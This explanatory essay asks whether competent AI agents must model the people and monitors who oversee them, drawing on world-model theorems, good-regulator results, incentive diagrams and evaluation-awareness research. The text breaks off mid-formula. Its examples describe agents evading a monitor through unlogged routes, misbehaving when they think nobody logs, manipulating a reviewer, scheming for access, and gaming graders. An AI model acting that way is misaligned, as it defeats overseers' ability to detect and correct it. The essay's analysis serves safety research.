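# Does competence among people force an AI agent to model its overseers?

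## What is meant by modelling an overseer, and what would make it unavoidable?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, to pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. An overseer is any person, program or institution that observes, grades, approves or corrects what an agent does. During training, the overseers include a program that scores each attempt. Before release, they include testers who run the agent through staged scenarios. Once the agent is at work, they include customers who complain, colleagues who review what it produces and software that monitors its logs. Overseer-modelling means holding information that predicts what an overseer will observe, reward or do, whether or not the agent acts on it.

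An agent that works among people has to predict some of them to do its job well. Long-horizon tasks are those with many dependent steps before anyone can judge success. Skill at these tasks may also force an agent to predict whoever checks it, but this is less obvious. Much of the disagreement comes from using "model" and "force" loosely.

### One agent, two overseers

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in a company's payment software. The task succeeds when a human reviewer accepts the change. A second AI model, the monitor, reads every command the agent runs and alerts the security team to anything suspicious. The agent's instructions don't mention the monitor.

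The agent succeeds here only if the reviewer approves its change, so it will waste fewer rounds of review if it can guess that she will reject a change that lacks a test. The monitor contributes nothing to the bug fix, and an agent could repair payment software all year without any information about the monitor. An argument that competence requires modelling the reviewer may therefore fail for the monitor, and it is easy to apply it to both without noticing.

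The agent could model either overseer at four levels:

1. General knowledge: it holds the information that companies test and monitor AI systems, much as it holds the information that banks employ auditors.
2. Detection: it infers that somebody is watching this particular episode.
3. Prediction: it predicts what this overseer will notice or reward. The reviewer will want a test; the monitor will flag any command that opens the file of passwords.
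4. Use: it chooses actions by that prediction. It writes the test because the reviewer will look for one, or leaves the password file alone because the monitor would raise an alarm (or, worse, opens it by a route the monitor does not log).

These look like successive steps, but an agent can reach use with very little detection. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour to gain power, separates general information about the world from "self-locating" information, such as a model's knowledge that it is this model, at this laboratory, under this reward signal. Training text is full of general information, but it is less certain that models have the self-locating kind, since a model may have memorised "I am GPT-4" as the reply to a question without that fact informing anything else it does. (Carlsmith is wary of relying on this argument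 where the fact shows up coherently across a model's behaviour.) But an agent may not need much self-locating information. A model could reason that, whoever it is and whatever the date, scoring well is probably a good policy.

An agent can also have information about an overseer without using it. Anthropic (2026) makes roughly this distinction in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes how the company tested those models. It calls awareness of a grader "nominal" when the model's internal state merely registers that a grader exists, and "exploitative" when the model considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

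An agent may also behave as if it were using a model of its overseer when it has none. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. It collected a great deal of reward without needing a concept of reward. Similarly, a coding agent may attach a test to every change simply because changes with tests scored well in training, a habit that pleases the reviewer but contains no information about her.

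### Where a model of the overseer could come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build language models. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and, when these are text, learns to predict what comes next. The result is called a base model. The internet text it trains on includes papers on AI testing, news about monitoring and arguments about whether AI systems behave when nobody is looking, so the model learns about oversight in general along with many other subjects.

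Supervised finetuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples, for instance good answers to coding requests. Then comes reinforcement learning (RL): the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour behind the high scores. The grader may be a person, a program that runs the code against tests, or another model that rates style. In RL from human feedback, the reward follows people's preferences. In RL with verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and code, it follows correctness. (Højmark and colleagues stretch "grader" to include a monitor that watches a deployed agent. It is clearer to call that monitor an overseer and keep "grader" for whatever scores attempts in training or testing.)

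A score doesn't show why an attempt succeeded. Suppose one attempt fixes the payment bug, and another guesses which hidden tests the grader will run and satisfies only those. Both get a passing score, so RL reinforces both.

### Three readings of "unavoidable"

On the strictest reading, overseer-modelling is *necessary*, meaning that no competent agent could lack it. Only a proof could establish this, because however many agents researchers examined, the next one might be an exception. A single agent with full task skill and no predictive information about its overseers would refute the claim. But it is hard to show that an agent lacks this information, because a tool that finds none may have missed it.

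On a weaker reading, modelling an overseer is the *default*, meaning that ordinary training reliably produces it even if an agent could acquire the same skill another way. Evidence for this has to come from training runs. Researchers would compare checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training) and look for the same growth across developers and kinds of task, especially where nobody had put material about oversight into the training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) lean towards this reading in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*. They saw reasoning about oversight increase during a training run at OpenAI, and they suggest that heavy RL on capable models "might convergently select for" such reasoning.

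Overseer-modelling may instead be *conditional*, appearing only with certain data or rewards. One could test this by training the same model with and without documents about AI testing, or with a grader that is easy to exploit and one that is not. If overseer-modelling disappears in one version while task skill survives, it was conditional. Anthropic found exploitative grader awareness almost exclusively in coding environments that it had classed as high-risk for exploiting a model-based grader. This suggests that overseer-modelling is conditional, at least for prediction and use.

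Carlsmith's treatment of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, shows why these readings need separate names. His main example is a robot butler, which must track where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, know the time to schedule appointments, and have information about its own abilities to judge which jobs it can do. A software assistant with live internet access would need much of the same information. Carlsmith therefore expects situational awareness by default, unless developers actively try to prevent it. But he doubts that every useful task strictly requires it, and says the need is less clear for coding. (Coding agents have since acquired browsers, memory and people to answer to, which makes them somewhat more like the assistant.) He also doubts that leaving information out of the training data would work for long, since a more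 sophisticated model can infer what the developer withheld. If he is right, something could be conditional on data in principle and still be very hard to avoid in practice.

The answer can differ across the four levels. Someone could consistently hold that an agent will have general knowledge of oversight by default, that it must predict the reviewer to get changes past her, and that it will act on predictions about the monitor only if the rewards are bad.

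### How researchers look for it

The easiest place to look for overseer modelling is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran an OpenAI model through test scenarios from Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models. In one scenario, which forbade using code for intermediate calculations, the model wrote "they may monitor" in its reasoning. In another, it speculated about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its work. Such text is vivid evidence of overseer modelling, but its absence is only weak evidence against it, because a model can act on information it never writes down.

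Researchers can also ask the model directly. Anthropic added a turn at the end of finished transcripts in which the model rated, from 0 to 1, how likely it was that the whole episode had been a synthetic evaluation. It averaged three ratings. But the question may prompt a conclusion that the model had not reached during the task.

Other methods go inside. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair suggested ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user:") and its partner suggested a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). They recorded the activations at the last token, or word-fragment, of each prompt, took the difference within each pair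 and averaged:

*v* = (1/16) × Σ (*a*<sub>use</sub> − *a*<sub>test</sub>)

The vector *v*, rescaled to length one, is a direction in the space of activations. The probe scores a new prompt by projecting its activations onto this direction. A high score means the prompt looks like ordinary use, and a low score means it looks like a test. However, the probe may be picking up some other difference between tests and real conversations. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that an apparent signal of this kind could reflect only familiarity with published benchmark questions. Even a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether that information affects behaviour, researchers use steering, in which they add or subtract the direction while the model runs and see what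 changes.

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one copy of a model turns an activation into a short description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The descriptions indicated awareness of a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. A description can be good enough for reconstruction and still contain inventions. For example, one NLA described a text as containing a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in it. Anthropic reads the descriptions for recurring themes and tries to confirm those themes by other means.

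All of these look for information. Højmark and colleagues go after use, by changing what the model believes about the grader and watching what it does. Their technique, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which some chosen claim is true. They make two copies of one model. For the first, the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python) and users who prefer explicit loops. For the second, the preferences are swapped. The measure is

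gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users do not) − (rate when users want them and the grader does not).

A positive gap means that the model's behaviour follows the grader. The documents give the two parties opposing preferences because, in earlier trials that included only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. A shift towards comprehensions could then have been an attempt to serve users. The researchers avoid stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model may take such a statement for a trap. The method cannot detect a model that predicts its grader well but ignores the prediction.

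When Anthropic compared NLA readings, probe scores and follow-up ratings on the same transcripts, the correlations were positive but small. Anthropic leaves open whether this is because evaluation awareness is several things or because some of the measurements are poor. A statement that a model "is aware of being tested" therefore means little unless the reader knows which instrument it came from.

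### Neighbouring terms

The butler that keeps track of its own body, the time and its abilities has *situational awareness*, the broadest of the terms in use. One part of this is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a prescription for ten times the normal dose of the blood thinner warfarin was queued for automatic dispensing with no pharmacist on duty. Claude Mythos 5 called this "a classic agentic safety test" in its reasoning and considered what the "correct" behaviour for the evaluation would be.

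*Grader awareness* is an internal representation that somebody or something will grade the agent's work. During another task, a coding agent found the finished reference solution in the project's history, used it, and justified the choice as ordinary engineering. The NLA's reading at that point described reasoning that had to look like good practice, not just like "matching the grader".

*Metagaming* is reasoning about feedback or oversight that the task does not mention. The coding agent would be metagaming if it reasoned that an unseen monitor might catch a shortcut, even if it was wrong about the monitor or had not decided whether it was in a test or doing real work. *Reward-seeking* means basing behaviour on what the model believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work by Højmark and colleagues, gives a clear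 example in which a user asked for a random odd number, stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4. Either behaviour can occur without the other, since a model may reason about hidden oversight and then disregard it, or seek reward from a grader that the prompt openly describes.

*Scheming*, in Carlsmith's sense, is performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for the model itself or for other AI systems. For example, a scheming coding agent might write careful patches for months because it expects the reviewer's trust to get it access to the live payment system. Scheming requires overseer-modelling at the level of use, but evidence of overseer-modelling is not by itself evidence of scheming, because the agent must also have goals beyond the present task and judge that playing along serves them.

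### Why a good score can mean less, and why ignorance is no cure

Testing relies on a model behaving the same way in tests as it will in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results were unreliable.

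Training has the same weakness. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that pursues the intention and a model that pursues the grade produce identical work, so they get the same score. Their work differs where the grader is mistaken or missing. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that behaves well only where it believes someone is monitoring it. In a setting with sensitive data, it might conclude that nobody keeps logs, and misbehave. If it is right, ordinary monitoring will not catch it. Developers may accidentally make this worse by turning the misbehaviour they do catch into new tests and training models until they pass.

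Predicting what overseers would object to can help an agent respect wishes they have not written down. The reviewer of the payment software would be appalled if the agent deleted a customer table to make a test pass, but no instruction forbids it. An agent that cannot predict her objection can respect it only by luck or by stopping to ask her about everything. This is a problem for early proposals in which agents do not model minds at all, on the view that the less an agent can predict about its overseers, the better. Predicting what she *would* object to if she saw it is different from predicting what she *will* notice, and an agent needs the second prediction to deceive her. However, both predictions draw on much the same information about how she reads a change.

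## Do theorems about world models show that a competent agent must model its overseers?

Showing that every competent agent models its overseers would take a proof, and the closest anyone has come is a theorem from Google DeepMind. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. In general, this doesn't imply that the agent must have learned a model of its overseers, even though they are part of that environment. The theorem comes close to supporting that conclusion for an overseer such as a code reviewer, who steps in often and in ways the agent can see and recover from, but it gives almost no support for a monitor that watches silently and rarely acts.

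### What the theorem assumes and proves

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use "world model" for everything from learned simulators to video generators. Richens and colleagues define it narrowly. They describe the environment as a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states and at least two actions. For every state *s* and action *a*, there is a probability *P* that the next state will be *s′*. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and they never change. The agent sees the whole state at every step and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. A world model is a set of estimates of the probabilities *P*, each within a known distance of the true value.

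The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. An agent must achieve a string of such goals in order, and the string's depth *n* is the number of goals in it. A composite goal consists of several strings, and the agent can achieve it by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The repair is a long string of actions and results, while finding the engineer is a single "eventually" goal.

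The agent is a rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. Richens and colleagues say an agent has failure rate δ if, for every composite goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible robot would succeed at a goal 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

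Theorem 1 states that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals. For any failure rate below 1, the error becomes arbitrarily small if the goals are deep enough, so even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it keeps to that failure rate on very long tasks.

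The proof works by offering the agent a kind of bet. Suppose a researcher wants to find the probability that a certain command sets off an alarm. She gives the agent a composite goal with two alternatives:

- press button A, then run the command 24 times with at most *k* alarms;
- press button B, then run the command 24 times with more than *k* alarms.

The agent's first action shows which alternative it is pursuing. She repeats the question with larger and larger *k*. If alarms are common, a good agent starts by pressing B and later switches to A. A perfect agent switches at the median number of alarms in 24 runs, which is close to 24 × *P*, so she can estimate *P* by dividing the switching point by 24. An agent with a failure rate above zero may switch a little early or late, which is why the bound includes δ. Each run takes two sub-goals (return to the right state and run the command,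 then get the required result) and the button takes one, so 24 runs need a goal of depth 49.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps, then applied the procedure using only the agents' behaviour. At a goal depth of 50, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well on average. However, these agents planned with an explicit world model built from their data. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover a model from behaviour, but it provides no evidence about whether an agent without a built-in model would develop one, and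 the case for that depends entirely on the proof.

At depth 1 the bound is useless because *n* − 1 is zero. A second theorem shows that an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve at the very next step need not hold a world model. It needs only a list of the best action for each target. Any such list would be optimal in an environment where every action has the same effects, whatever their probabilities, so the list doesn't narrow down any probability.

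A short-sighted agent may still know something about its overseers. If it can pick the command most likely to set off the monitor, it has predictive information about the monitor, even though nobody could work out the odds of an alarm from its choices. Theorem 2 shows only that such an agent does not need a world model in the technical sense, which is a higher standard than modelling its overseers.

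### How much ignorance the bound allows

Suppose the monitor intervenes with probability 0.01 when the agent runs a certain command. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 50, the permitted error is

√( 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / (49 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.021.

This limit is about twice the probability, so an estimate of zero is well within it, and the theorem allows the agent to be ignorant of the monitor. In the bet, the chance of 24 runs without any intervention is 0.99<sup>24</sup>, or about 79%, so the best choice is always "at most *k*", even when *k* is zero. An agent that knew nothing about the monitor and assumed it would never intervene would choose the same way.

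| Chance of intervention *P* | Goal depth *n* | Failure rate δ | Permitted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 221 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 881 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 881 | 0.9 | 0.015 |

The same agent must have a fair idea of a reviewer who rejects half of all changes, because the permitted error there is only about a fifth of the probability. For the monitor, the bound begins to exclude an estimate of zero only beyond a depth of 221, and the error comes down to 0.005 only at about 881. Richens and colleagues make the general point themselves: an imperfect agent with a limited horizon may not have to learn rare transitions. (They also derive a faster rate of improvement for nearly perfect agents, but it applies only when the expected number of rare events is large. In 24 runs the expected number of interventions is about a quarter of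 one.)

In the proof, depth comes from meeting the same situation repeatedly. An agent that runs thousands of commands in a session may therefore still fall short of a depth of 881, because a thousand different commands, each run once, do not amount to a deep goal about the monitor.

Still, a particular task can force the agent to learn something that the bound does not require. Suppose one command sometimes provokes an intervention that ruins the task, and a second command does the same work without ever provoking one. An agent that runs the risky command 24 times completes the task only 79% of the time, while the best possible agent uses the safe command and always completes it. That shortfall is more than a failure rate of 0.1 allows, so a competent agent must have information about which command is safer. It needs this information because interventions spoil the task and the agent can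 avoid them. Neither condition holds when a monitor only keeps a log.

### From a world model to a model of the overseer

In the earlier example, a coding agent repairs payment software under a reviewer and a monitor. Even if the agent has a world model, we can conclude that it models either of these overseers only after checking several of the theorem's assumptions.

One is whether the overseer is part of the state. The theorem recovers probabilities only for the states the analyst has included in the description. If these include the files, the test results and the reviewer's verdict, the recovered model will include the chance that a change without a test is rejected. This is a limited prediction about the reviewer, because it doesn't separate her preferences from other causes of rejection, such as a crashed build server. If the description leaves out the monitor's log, even a perfect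 world model contains nothing about the monitor. Zhu makes the general point that a world model needs to capture only the aspects of the environment that are useful for its purpose.

The analyst could add the log to the description, but then the agent would have to be good at goals that involve the log, such as choosing well between running a command with at most two alarms and running it with more than two. Nobody gives a coding agent a goal like this. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof needs only a small set of *n* composite goals, and they think other simple tasks would also work. But the goals in the proof all concern the transition whose probability the analyst wants to recover.

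*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) requires even less of the agent. The original bet on 24 runs, written out in full, lists every possible order of alarms and non-alarms, about 17 million alternatives. Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, such as an alarm on each of the next three runs or no alarm on any of the next 24, so the theorem applies to much less general agents. The error also shrinks faster with depth, roughly as (log *n*)/*n*. But the goals still mention the alarm, so neither version covers an agent that is excellent at fixing bugs but has never been asked to do anything about alarms.

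The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true of the most serious interventions. If a reviewer rejects a change, the agent can revise it and submit again, but if the company shuts the agent down permanently, no sequence of actions brings it back. The proof requires the agent to return to the same situation and try again many times, so it doesn't work when one possible result is the end of the agent. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that a competent agent should know most about the interventions it can't undo, though that claim may be true.

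Overseers also learn. A reviewer who has let through a bad patch becomes stricter, and a security team that finds a gap in its monitor closes it. Both changes violate the assumption that the probabilities never change. An analyst can fix this by adding the reviewer's current strictness to the state, but the agent can't see that strictness, so this violates the assumption of full observation.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem shows only that the information exists in how the agent would choose if given many different goals. Richens and colleagues say it does not show that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan, and that it supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would also hold the information in this sense. A coding agent could therefore hold accurate information about the monitor in this way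 without that information affecting any of its bug fixes.

### Does the 2026 extension reach hidden monitors?

The monitor in the example is hidden, and the original proof covers only agents that see everything. Cifuentes removed this restriction and the assumption that the agent never acts at random.

The result is weaker if the agent can choose at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives gets at least half of the best possible success while revealing nothing about the odds. The error bound is also looser. For the monitor that intervenes 1% of the time, with 24 runs and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound rises from about 0.02 to about 0.09, which is about nine times the probability of intervention.

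The looser bound still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and even when every state looks the same to it, so the theorem now formally covers hidden monitors. Strangely, an agent that can never tell where it is apparently has to hold an accurate model of its surroundings. This is because the goals in the proof require almost no skill at navigating. The agent makes one real decision, at the first step, when it chooses between "at most *k* alarms" and "more than *k*". After that it can act at random, because in a finite environment with no dead ends and no time limit, it will eventually return to the right state and run the command as often as the goal requires.

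Cifuentes discusses two assumptions behind this result. The first is that goals refer to the true state of the environment, such as whether the monitor really raised an alarm, so an agent can achieve one without ever knowing it has. The result could fail if goals referred only to what the agent observes. In an environment where every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals does not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from the policy. How much one could recover in less extreme cases is an open problem. The second assumption is that slow success counts as much as fast success. Otherwise, acting at random would no longer be optimal, and Cifuentes allows that the theorem might be false.

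So the extension applies to the payment agent's monitor only if someone requires the agent to meet goals about what the monitor's log actually contains. The company judges the agent only by whether the bug is gone and the reviewer is satisfied. If the monitor leaves no trace that the agent can see, the agent could meet the company's standard perfectly without having any information about the monitor. A monitor that sometimes blocks a command is a more promising case, because the agent observes the block. Cifuentes leaves open whether a version of the theorem holds there.

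The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent, however it became so. An agent with no experience of a monitor and no description of one would have no way to become good at goals about it. The theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to that agent.

### Agents that have to cope with change

An agent can be general by achieving many goals in one fixed environment, or by achieving a single goal as its environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with enough of these changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what as well as which events occur together.

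Their agent makes a decision and receives a score. Its regret is the gap between its expected score and the best possible one. Richens and Everitt require the regret to stay small under every "local intervention", meaning a change to one variable that doesn't depend on the others, such as fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. The regret must also stay small under random mixtures of these changes, which include adding noise to a variable. The agent is told what each change is but can't practise under it. One can then recover an approximate causal model of the variables that influence the score from the agent's decisions, and for small regret the model's error grows in proportion to the regret. The only exceptions are in environments whose probabilities happen to cancel out exactly. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received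 a certain treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to judge their risks she needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms she sees.

The theorem covers only variables that influence the score. The reviewer's standards influence whether she accepts a change, so an agent that did well however those standards shifted would need a causal model of them. A monitor that only writes to a log doesn't influence the score, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent must model it. But the monitor does influence the score if somebody reads the log and can revoke the agent's access before the work is done.

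However, the required robustness is severe. It includes changes to every variable in the environment, and an agent that has only worked under one review policy has not shown that kind of robustness. The 2024 theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifying an image, which excludes most of what agents do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed that limit and applied the result to tasks with many steps and partial observation. They also found conditions under which the behaviour of one robust agent is enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment. If one of those agents is an overseer, this is probably the closest result to a proof that the robust agent models its overseer. But the result concerns the overseer's best policy, and a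 tired reviewer may not follow it.

Richens and colleagues show that coping with change takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals. Suppose that an alert from the monitor and a rejection from the reviewer always arrive in the same step. An agent can predict the pair perfectly, and plan for any goal, without knowing whether the alert causes the rejection. Once the company switches the alerts off, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the rejections will continue. An agent can therefore be very good at long tasks under stable oversight and still have no basis for predicting what happens when the oversight changes.

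### The older argument from good regulators

The belief that control requires a model goes back to a 1970 paper by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." Many writers still accept the title's claim. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, rejects the use of the theorem to argue for machine consciousness but fully accepts that regulation requires internal models. If this were right, the question about overseers would be nearly settled, since an agent that reliably keeps its reviewer satisfied is regulating her verdicts.

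Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Their regulator sees the state of the system directly and chooses an output. It counts as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which technically means minimising the outcome's entropy. They showed that the best such regulator, without needless randomness, always responds to the same state in the same way, and they called this regulator a model of the system. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that copied its input to its output would qualify. Richens and colleagues add that the regulator could do the same thing in every state. By this standard, a coding agent that always submits an empty change and always gets the same rejection counts as both a good regulator and a model of its reviewer.

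Wentworth repaired the theorem by adding a memory problem. The regulator receives some data about the system, decides what to keep, and only later learns which of many tasks it has to perform. It must perform optimally and store as little as possible. The tasks must also be varied enough that any difference in what the data imply about the system would change the best action in at least one of them. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores is equivalent to the probability of each possible state of the system given the data, which is a genuine model of the system.

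Coding agents face a similar problem when they compress a long project history into notes before their next assignment. If a later assignment may depend on what the reviewer dislikes, the best notes will record those dislikes. But the notes should also be short, so the best ones leave out a monitor that makes no difference to any assignment. Wentworth's is the only one of these results in which efficiency is a reason not to model something.

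*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that every good regulator has a model but changes what having a model means. In this version, an agent regulates well if, from suitable starting conditions, it and its environment stay forever within limits that an observer has chosen. The paper proves that the observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to new sensor inputs. But these beliefs depend on the observer's choices as well as on the agent, and they may be trivial. Suppose a coding agent never opens the password file, out of habit, and so never trips the alarm on it. An observer can interpret it as believing only that the monitor is in some state or other. The theorem holds for this agent, although the agent has no useful information about its overseer.

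### Can solitary tasks produce social skill?

Richens and colleagues suggest that the ability to understand others could grow from a world model needed for simpler tasks. The tasks in their proof are either-or navigation problems for an agent alone in its environment. An animal that had to get navigation tasks right the first time, perhaps because it would otherwise die, would on their account need a world model, which can also support social cognition, imagination, causal reasoning and much else. They suggest that this could explain away theories that attribute such abilities to special pressures, including Dunbar's 1998 social brain hypothesis, which points to social complexity.

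An agent can have a world model without social cognition, because a model of an environment with nobody in it makes no predictions about anybody. Solitary tasks might produce a general ability to learn and use models, which an agent could later apply to its colleagues, but it would still need information about them. The appeal to death also fits the theorem poorly, because the theorem excludes states with no way back, and death is such a state. Even if solitary tasks could have produced these abilities, that would not show that they did so in primates, and Dunbar's hypothesis is about what actually happened.

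If Richens and colleagues are right, an agent trained alone on hard puzzles should quickly learn to predict a reviewer when it first meets one. If the ability to model others comes from social pressure instead, that agent should learn more slowly than an equally skilled one trained among people. Language models are poor subjects for this comparison because even a model that does all its reinforcement learning alone has already processed an enormous amount of text about people judging one another's work.

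## When does a task reward predicting the people who check the work?

The world-model theorems concern what a competent agent must know, whereas training reinforces whatever raises the agent's score. An agent gains by predicting an overseer if the overseer's judgement affects the agent's reward and the agent's best action depends on what that judgement will be. The reviewer of the payment software usually meets both conditions, but a monitor that only keeps a log meets neither.

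### Drawing the incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to check for such gains with a causal influence diagram, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Some nodes stand for facts about the world, one stands for the agent's decision, and at least one stands for utility, which in training is the reward. An arrow means one thing directly affects another. If an arrow leads from a fact to the decision, the agent sees that fact before it acts.

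The payment agent sees the bug report and the reviewer's comments on earlier changes, but it can't see her standards directly. Its decision is which change to submit. The diagram has these arrows:

- bug report → agent's change
- reviewer's standards → her earlier comments → agent's change
- agent's change → verdict
- reviewer's standards → verdict → reward
- agent's change → monitor's log
- monitor's settings → monitor's log

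No arrow leaves the log. Everitt and colleagues prove a test for each of several incentives, and three of them matter here.

A fact has *value of information* if the best achievable reward would rise if the agent could see the fact before deciding. To test for this, we add an arrow from the fact to the decision, hold fixed the decision and everything else the agent sees, and check whether the fact could still improve a forecast of the reward. The reviewer's standards pass this test because they affect the verdict, while the monitor's settings fail because they affect only the log.

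A task creates a *response incentive* for a fact when every optimal agent would act differently, in at least some circumstances, if that fact were different. This requires a path of arrows from the fact to the decision through useful observations. The reviewer's standards qualify because they shape the comments the agent reads, but the agent doesn't need to represent the standards separately. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university program that predicts applicants' grades from the high school they attended. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grades, so the best predictor responds to race without observing it.

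An *instrumental control incentive* exists when the agent can gain reward by influencing something. This requires a path of arrows from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. Such a path runs through the reviewer's verdict but not through her standards, although it would run through them too if the agent could attach a note that persuaded her to lower them. Everitt and colleagues connect this incentive to the worry that an advanced AI system would manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward.

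Suppose somebody reads the log and lowers the agent's score after an alarm. This adds an arrow from the log to the reward, so the agent now benefits from knowing the monitor's settings. It can gain by keeping alarms out of the log, whether by behaving well or by evading detection. If automated tests replace the reviewer in deciding the reward, the arrow from her verdict to the reward disappears, and the agent no longer benefits from predicting her standards.

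Predicting an overseer can help an agent score better even if nothing the overseer does affects the reward. Suppose one security policy determines both the monitor's settings and the hidden tests that score the agent. The settings then contain clues about the tests, which the agent could use to raise its score. To rule out any gain from predicting the overseer, a developer has to check whether the overseer's behavior and the reward share a cause, as well as whether one directly affects the other.

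A negative result is conclusive if the diagram is right, because it holds for any probabilities. A positive result means only that some probabilities would create the incentive, and the diagram can't show how strong that incentive would be. The tests cover a single decision, so an analyst must treat a long task as a single choice of policy or fix the later decisions in advance. They also describe optimal agents, which training may not produce.

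### What a prediction is worth

To find the size of the gain we need numbers. Suppose the agent must send a reviewer a report on the payment failure. Half of the reviewers are strict and half are lenient, and the chance of approval depends on the length of the report:

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long report | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Short report | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

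An agent that can't tell whether its reviewer is strict or lenient should send the long report, which succeeds 70% of the time. If it can tell, it should send the long report to strict reviewers and the short one to lenient reviewers, which succeeds 90% of the time. Perfect prediction therefore raises the success rate by 20 percentage points.

Predicting the reviewer helps the agent only if its predictions are accurate enough. If the agent identifies either kind of reviewer correctly with probability *q* and acts on its guess, its success rate is 0.35 + 0.55*q*. At 80% accuracy this is 0.79. Below about 64% accuracy it falls under 0.7, and the agent would do better to always send the long report.

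The gain also depends on how much the reviewers differ. If nine in ten are strict, always sending the long report succeeds 86% of the time, so perfect prediction adds only 4 percentage points. If all of them are strict, prediction adds nothing, because always sending the long report does just as well. If both kinds of reviewer approve a report exactly when it is correct, the agent should send whichever report is more likely to be correct, and predicting the reviewer again adds nothing.

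A lookup table with two entries, "strict: long" and "lenient: short", is enough for the agent to collect the full 0.2. The table is a minimal model of the overseers, since it predicts what each will reward, but it contains no information about why. The agent can use it with a new reviewer only if it can tell whether she is strict or lenient.

### How little of the overseer a plan needs

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out more generally what a model can leave out without making plans worse. They study agents that plan by estimating how good each state is. Given a policy π and a current set of estimates *v*, the planner computes a new estimate for each state *s*:

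*T*<sub>π</sub>*v*(*s*) = E[ *r*(*s*, *A*) + γ*v*(*S′*) ]

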